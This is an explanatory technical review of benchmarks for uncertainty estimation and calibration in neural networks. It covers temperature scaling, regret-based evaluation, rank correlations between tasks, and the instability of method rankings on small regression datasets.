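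Temperature scaling creates the same trade-off in the newer designs. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE on corrupted images by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Averaging would tend to make such underconfident networks even less confident, so an ensemble of them could be worse calibrated than its members on ordinary images and better calibrated under strong corruption. A fair comparison between an ensemble and a larger network would first have to correct the confidence of both on ordinary data.

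The effect of architecture also varies between datasets. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues observed that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet.

Large-scale pretraining does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), networks pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.400 on cloudy scenes before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. General-purpose networks did better, at 0.241 before scaling and 0.251 after. An approximate Bayesian final layer based on a Gaussian process was the least overconfident under shift and about as accurate as the alternatives, but less well calibrated on clear images. The pretrained networks were frozen in these tests, so fine-tuning them might change the results.

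## Rankings across tasks, datasets and repeated runs

The ranking of methods has changed several times across these comparisons. MFVI did best on MNIST but failed on the Criteo advertising data, and the two retinal benchmarks ranked methods in nearly opposite orders. Such changes can reflect real differences in the methods' strengths or chance, since retraining a network on slightly different data changes its score. Two recent benchmarks ranked a fixed list of methods on several tasks, and two other papers repeated one kind of test many times to measure how much scores vary.

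### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares 19 methods on 13 tasks. The methods include MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks and several newer methods that need only one forward pass. For ImageNet, the team trained each method for 50 epochs, starting from pretrained ResNet-50 networks, and ran the best settings with five random seeds. They left one method out of the ImageNet tests because it was unstable and needed too much memory.

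A method that makes several predictions per image needs a formula to combine them into one uncertainty value, such as the entropy of their average or the disagreement between them. The team tried 14 formulas and used the best one. This shows what each method can achieve, but a user would have to know in advance which formula to pick.

| Task on ImageNet | Score | Methods that stand out | Differences between methods |
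|---|---|---|---|
| Telling corrupted images (severity 2) from clean ones | AUROC | Mahalanobis | large, with the lowest score at 0.675 |
| Recognising ambiguous images | rank correlation with human disagreement | none | nearly all between 0.37 and 0.46 |
| Detecting the network's own errors | AUROC | two evidential networks | most within 0.014 of a single network |
| Declining uncertain predictions | area under the accuracy curve | none | all but Mahalanobis above 0.91 |
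| Calibration | ECE | Laplace, temperature scaling | both far better than a single network |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It did best at detecting corruption partly because the team fitted its detector on a mix of clean images and images with severity-2 corruptions. Its advantage vanished at severity 3, and it was useless for detecting errors on ordinary images.

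Evidential networks output a distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass. They were the best at detecting their own errors but also made more errors, so they no longer ranked first when methods were scored on the accuracy of the predictions they kept, as in the referral curves for retinal screening. Laplace and temperature scaling detected errors no better than a single network but had a much lower ECE. Both use held-out data to adjust confidence, which can correct the level of confidence while barely changing how the predictions rank by confidence.

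### Rank correlations

To measure how well two tasks agree, a researcher can rank $n$ methods on each task and take the difference $d_m$ between the two ranks of method $m$. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The main chart by Mucsányi and colleagues instead uses ordinary (Pearson) correlations between the scores, but they report that rankings give similar results. Most correlations between tasks were moderate. Scores for detecting corrupted images were only weakly related to scores on the other tasks, and the score for declining predictions mostly rose and fell with accuracy.

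The team also ranked the methods on CIFAR-10. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was 0.5 or lower. They conclude that CIFAR-10 performance should not substitute for ImageNet performance. This extends the 2019 Google study's warning about MNIST.

But the CIFAR-10 tests also used a different network, a WideResNet-28-10 instead of a ResNet-50. Laplace used a different prediction formula on ImageNet, because the one used on CIFAR-10 would have needed about 450 GB of memory there. And where most methods score within 0.014 of each other, a tiny difference can move a method several places, so a low rank correlation between two such lists is weak evidence of whether the choice of method matters.

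The results on corrupted ImageNet images look more encouraging than earlier ones. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates stay trustworthy under shift on ImageNet. This holds for how the estimates rank predictions, which is all that AUROC measures, but not necessarily for calibration. Their main evidence on calibration under shift comes from severity 1, the mildest level. The Google study found the largest calibration errors under strong corruption.

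### Regret as a test of uncertainty

Researchers often test how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty by using it to detect unfamiliar images. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that this tests something else. The best possible detector uses the ratio of how common an input is in the unfamiliar data to how common it is in the training data, which doesn't depend on the labels or on the network's mistakes.

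They propose to measure regret, the part of a network's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Let $p^*_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an image and $q_k$ the network's prediction. With the logarithmic loss,

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\log q_k=\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\log p^*_k}_{\text{ambiguity of the image}}+\underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k\log\frac{p^*_k}{q_k}}_{\text{regret}}.$$

Suppose half of people would call a blurred animal a cat and half would call it a dog, and the network gives each class 50%. The expected loss is 0.69, all of it from ambiguity, so the regret is zero. If a second image clearly shows a cat and the network gives "cat" only 55%, the expected loss is 0.60, and all of it is regret. A user who wants to avoid mistakes should decline the first image before the second, while a user looking for where the network could improve should pick the second.

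Calculating regret requires the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack, so the team used datasets in which several people labelled each image and treated their votes as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The others are eight datasets from the DCIC collection, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guessed others' ages from photos of their faces.

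Each method's uncertainty estimates rank the test images from most to least certain. The method's score is the regret on the most certain share of images, averaged over all possible shares. The normalised score is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one. These test images all come from the same source as the training data, so the regret results do not cover dataset shift.

### Fourteen methods, ranked several ways

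The table shows seven of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, with their ranks in brackets. The unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100. In active learning, the method chooses which images to label next, and the score is the accuracy of the retrained networks. Lower regret is better.

| | Accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar images, AUROC | Active learning | Normalised regret | Raw regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.9 | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
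| BatchEnsemble | 93.6 | 0.875 (3) | 0.815 (2) | 0.457 (6) | 0.163 (5) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8 | 0.872 (4) | 0.775 (8) | 0.476 (7) | 0.191 (7) |
| Last-layer dropout | 94.9 | 0.834 (8) | 0.786 (5) | 0.540 (10) | 0.197 (9) |
| MFVI | 89.1 | 0.831 (9) | 0.623 (14) | 0.375 (4) | 0.175 (6) |
| SWAG | 90.0 | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
| Evidential network | 90.3 | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |

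The deep ensemble ranks first at detecting unfamiliar images and in active learning but eighth on normalised regret. SWAG ranks eleventh at detecting unfamiliar images and second on normalised regret. Among just the deep ensemble, Laplace, dropout, MFVI and SWAG, the ranks in that order are 1 to 5 for detecting unfamiliar images and 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1 for normalised regret. The squared differences between these ranks add up to 34, so the rank correlation is $1-6\times34/120=-0.7$. Over all 14 methods, the rank correlation is 0.18.

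That difference shows how much a rank correlation depends on which methods a study includes. If we treat the 14 methods as a random sample, the observed correlation of 0.18 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. Training noise is a smaller concern here. In Paplhám and colleagues' comparison of two random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.93 for regret and 0.91 for unfamiliar images.

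| Rank correlation | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and unfamiliar images (similar / very different) | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and declining predictions | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians exclude three datasets on which rankings were unstable across two seeds. Methods usually rank similarly on regret and on declining to predict, because the images with the highest expected loss also tend to have the highest regret. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between these two rankings fell to 0.25, although the regret rankings from two seeds still had a correlation of 0.82.

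Normalising regret changes the rankings a great deal. The evidential network has the best normalised regret but the worst raw regret, six times the deep ensemble's, because it ranks its errors well but makes much larger ones. A user choosing one system would care more about raw regret, on which SWAG ranks first and the deep ensemble third. SWAG ranks first even though it is about five points less accurate than the networks it started from.

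The ranking also depends on which uncertainty measure a researcher computes from the same predictions. The table uses disagreement between members or samples. When the loss counts mistakes, Paplhám and colleagues define disagreement as the members' average top probability minus the top probability of their averaged prediction. For two classes and three members that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement is $0.9-0.633=0.267$. If they give A 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, it is zero, because all three choose A. A method whose samples nearly always choose the same class therefore gives most images a value of zero and cannot rank them. With this loss, Laplace has a normalised regret of 0.969 when scored by disagreement, which is almost random, but 0.103 when scored by the average uncertainty of its individual samples. Switching to this second measure lowers the deep ensemble's regret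 from 0.347 to 0.072 and moves it from sixth place to first.

This supports the finding by Abe and colleagues that disagreement between members adds little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. It also means a poor rank on a benchmark may reflect the choice of formula more than the method.

### Ambiguous images and model error

Many researchers want separate values for ambiguity in the data and the model's lack of knowledge. They usually use the entropy split introduced earlier, which estimates the first from the members' own uncertainty and the second from their disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two values had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods they could test on ImageNet, so the split hardly separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

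Some correlation is unavoidable, since networks may also know less about images that people find ambiguous. To estimate how much, the team compared human disagreement with the spread of each method's predictions and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formulas were at fault. As an alternative, they paired the Mahalanobis value with a single network's entropy and found a correlation of only 0.15.

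Paplhám and colleagues dispute the inference. On CIFAR-10H, the true ambiguity of an image and the network's regret have a median rank correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two should also be strongly correlated. The studies reach different figures partly because they define model error differently. Regret includes mistakes that all of a method's samples share, which the spread of the predictions misses, so regret is the better measure of how much a user loses because of what the model has not learned.

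High correlation alone therefore doesn't show that an estimate has failed, but the estimates didn't do well on the more direct test either. On the two DCIC datasets where expected loss and regret clearly differ, combining a method's two values came only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-off than using the better value alone.

### Repeating a comparison on small training sets

All these rankings come from large or moderately large training sets. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a single network, MC dropout, SWAG, MFVI, a deep ensemble and conformal prediction on five regression datasets, using 30 to 500 training examples. For each training size, they drew 50 random subsets from a pool, trained every method on each subset and tested it on a fixed test set.

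Their main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution and $y$ the true value, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz.$$

A lower CRPS is better, and for a prediction without any spread, CRPS equals the absolute error. It penalizes overconfidence much less than NLL does. If a Gaussian prediction misses the true value by 1, reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises its CRPS from 0.60 to 0.94 and its NLL from 1.42 to 48.6. This helps explain why CRPS varied less than NLL between subsets.

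To separate real differences from luck, Zhan and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model. Let $y_{m,i}$ be the CRPS of method $m$ after training on subset $i$:

$$y_{m,i}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_m+\gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2),\qquad \gamma_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_\gamma^2),\qquad \mu_m\sim\mathcal N(\mu_0,\tau^2).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's average score, $\gamma_i$ is how hard subset $i$ is for all methods, and $\sigma_m$ is the method's variability. The last term pulls the averages slightly towards one another. The team drew samples from the posterior of all these quantities. The table gives the share of samples in which dropout had a lower $\mu$ than the ensemble, which is the probability that dropout is better on average.

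| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (efficiency of buildings) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete (compressive strength) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (robot kinematics) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (hydrodynamics) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

The ranking of dropout and the ensemble varies with the dataset and the number of examples, so a test on one dataset at one size could favor either method or show no difference. On Energy, dropout almost certainly does better than the ensemble at 50 examples and almost certainly does worse at 200. The ensemble does better on Yacht at every size, and the two are level on Concrete at 200 examples.

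The difference can be small even when the probability is near 0 or 1. On Energy at 200 examples, the average CRPS is 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble, with standard deviations between subsets of 0.010 and 0.012. If the two varied independently, the ensemble would win on only about 63% of new subsets. On Concrete at 200 examples, dropout and the ensemble score almost the same (0.423 and 0.422), and MFVI beats both with 0.388.

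Zhan and colleagues' average scores over 50 runs show the early reversal on the synthetic data, although they write that averages conceal it. At 30 examples the ensemble is ahead by 0.223 to 0.240, and at 50 examples dropout is ahead by 0.192 to 0.206. A single run might easily not show the reversal.

The larger subsets are less independent than the model assumes. Two random subsets of 500 examples from Concrete's pool of 721 share about 347 on average. Scores from fresh data would probably vary more, so the probabilities at the larger sizes may look more certain than they should.

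### The minimum detectable difference

Being sure which method has the better average is different from expecting the next experiment to agree. For this second question, Zhan and colleagues calculate a minimum detectable difference. The gap between two methods in a new experiment has a variance of

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{pred}}^2=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B\mid y)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2,$$

where $y$ stands for all the observed scores. The first term is the remaining doubt about the averages, and the other two are the variability of a single run of each method. For an 80% chance that the new gap has the right sign, the true gap must be at least $0.84\,\sigma_{\mathrm{pred}}$. (The paper's appendix gives 1.28 instead of 0.84, but that is the multiplier for 90%, and the reported results fit 0.84.)

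On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout leads by 0.015 and the threshold is 0.021, which implies that $\sigma_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is about 0.025. The lead is therefore 0.6 standard deviations, which gives dropout a 73% chance of being ahead in a new experiment, close to the 72% in the paper. The probability that dropout is better on average is still 1.00, because 50 subsets determine the averages precisely.

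"Detect" here means only that the better method comes out ahead, by any margin, on one new training subset. The 80% standard can be met by using more data or by averaging over more subsets. Averaging over two new subsets would raise the chance of detection to about 80%, and five would raise it to about 90%. For small networks that train in seconds, repeating the training is easier than using more data.

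Repeated runs do not settle which score to use. Zhan and colleagues also ranked the methods by the interval score, which rewards narrow intervals that contain the true value. The median Kendall's $\tau$ (another rank correlation) between this ranking and the CRPS ranking was about 0.58 at 30 examples and 0.75 at 500.

### Small networks without shift

These experiments are a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one run or one small dataset. They do not overturn the large image studies, because they used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and at most 500 training examples, while CIFAR-10 alone supplied 50,000 training images in those studies. They also do not test dataset shift, because their test data came from the same source as their training data.

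The ensembles were also poorly trained. On the synthetic data with 500 examples, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 84% for dropout, 56% for the ensemble and 4% for the single network. The single network had learned to predict almost no spread. This can happen when a network overfits, because shrinking the predicted variance then improves the training loss. An ensemble of such networks gets nearly all its uncertainty from differences between its members' predictions, so dropout's wins may partly reflect better protection against overfitting.

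With 30 examples from the synthetic data, SWAG trained successfully in only 58% of the runs. The team excluded the failed runs, but SWAG's average CRPS was still 1.40, compared with 0.22 for the ensemble.

### When one run misleads

The same group investigated the training problem in a companion paper, *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained four methods on six regression datasets with 10 to 2,000 examples, again with 50 runs per size. As expected, scores varied less as the training set grew for MC dropout, and usually for MFVI. But for single networks and deep ensembles, the variance rose sharply at intermediate sizes on three of the real datasets, peaking at 500 examples on Kin8nm.

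At that peak, a single network's score from one run differed from the 50-run average by 40.4% (root mean square), and only 14.0% of runs came within 10% of the average. On data from Seoul's bicycle hire scheme, the figures were 93.6% and 5.9%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 20% and 9% of runs would have come that close. The shortfall suggests a few very bad runs pull the average away from the typical result, in which case the median would be a better summary.

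The paper also reports that the variance of the score predicts the error of a single run, with rank correlations above 0.96 on every real dataset. This nearly follows from the definitions, because the root-mean-square error of one run is the standard deviation across runs. Repeating a run a few times is still a practical way to find where a single result is unreliable.

The peak changes how we should read the Kin8nm row in the earlier table. In *Unstable Rankings*, the ensemble's average CRPS on Kin8nm worsened from 0.466 at 100 examples to 0.537 at 500, with a standard deviation of 0.154, while dropout's improved from 0.427 to 0.251. Dropout's probability of 1.00 at 500 examples therefore reflects a failure in training the ensemble's members and is little evidence about the value of averaging them.

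The likely cause is the loss function. These networks predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input, and the gradient of the NLL with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If two examples have the same error but the network predicts a $\sigma$ of 0.1 for one and 1 for the other, the first has 100 times the influence on the mean. Training then concentrates on examples with a small predicted $\sigma$, and the network may never learn the rest.

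In 2022, Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, a modified loss that multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratio in the example falls from 100 to 10. In the companion paper, Zhan and colleagues found that this change made the variance of single networks and ensembles much more regular. They do not claim that it fully explains the peaks, but training the ensemble this way would make the comparison with dropout fairer on small datasets.
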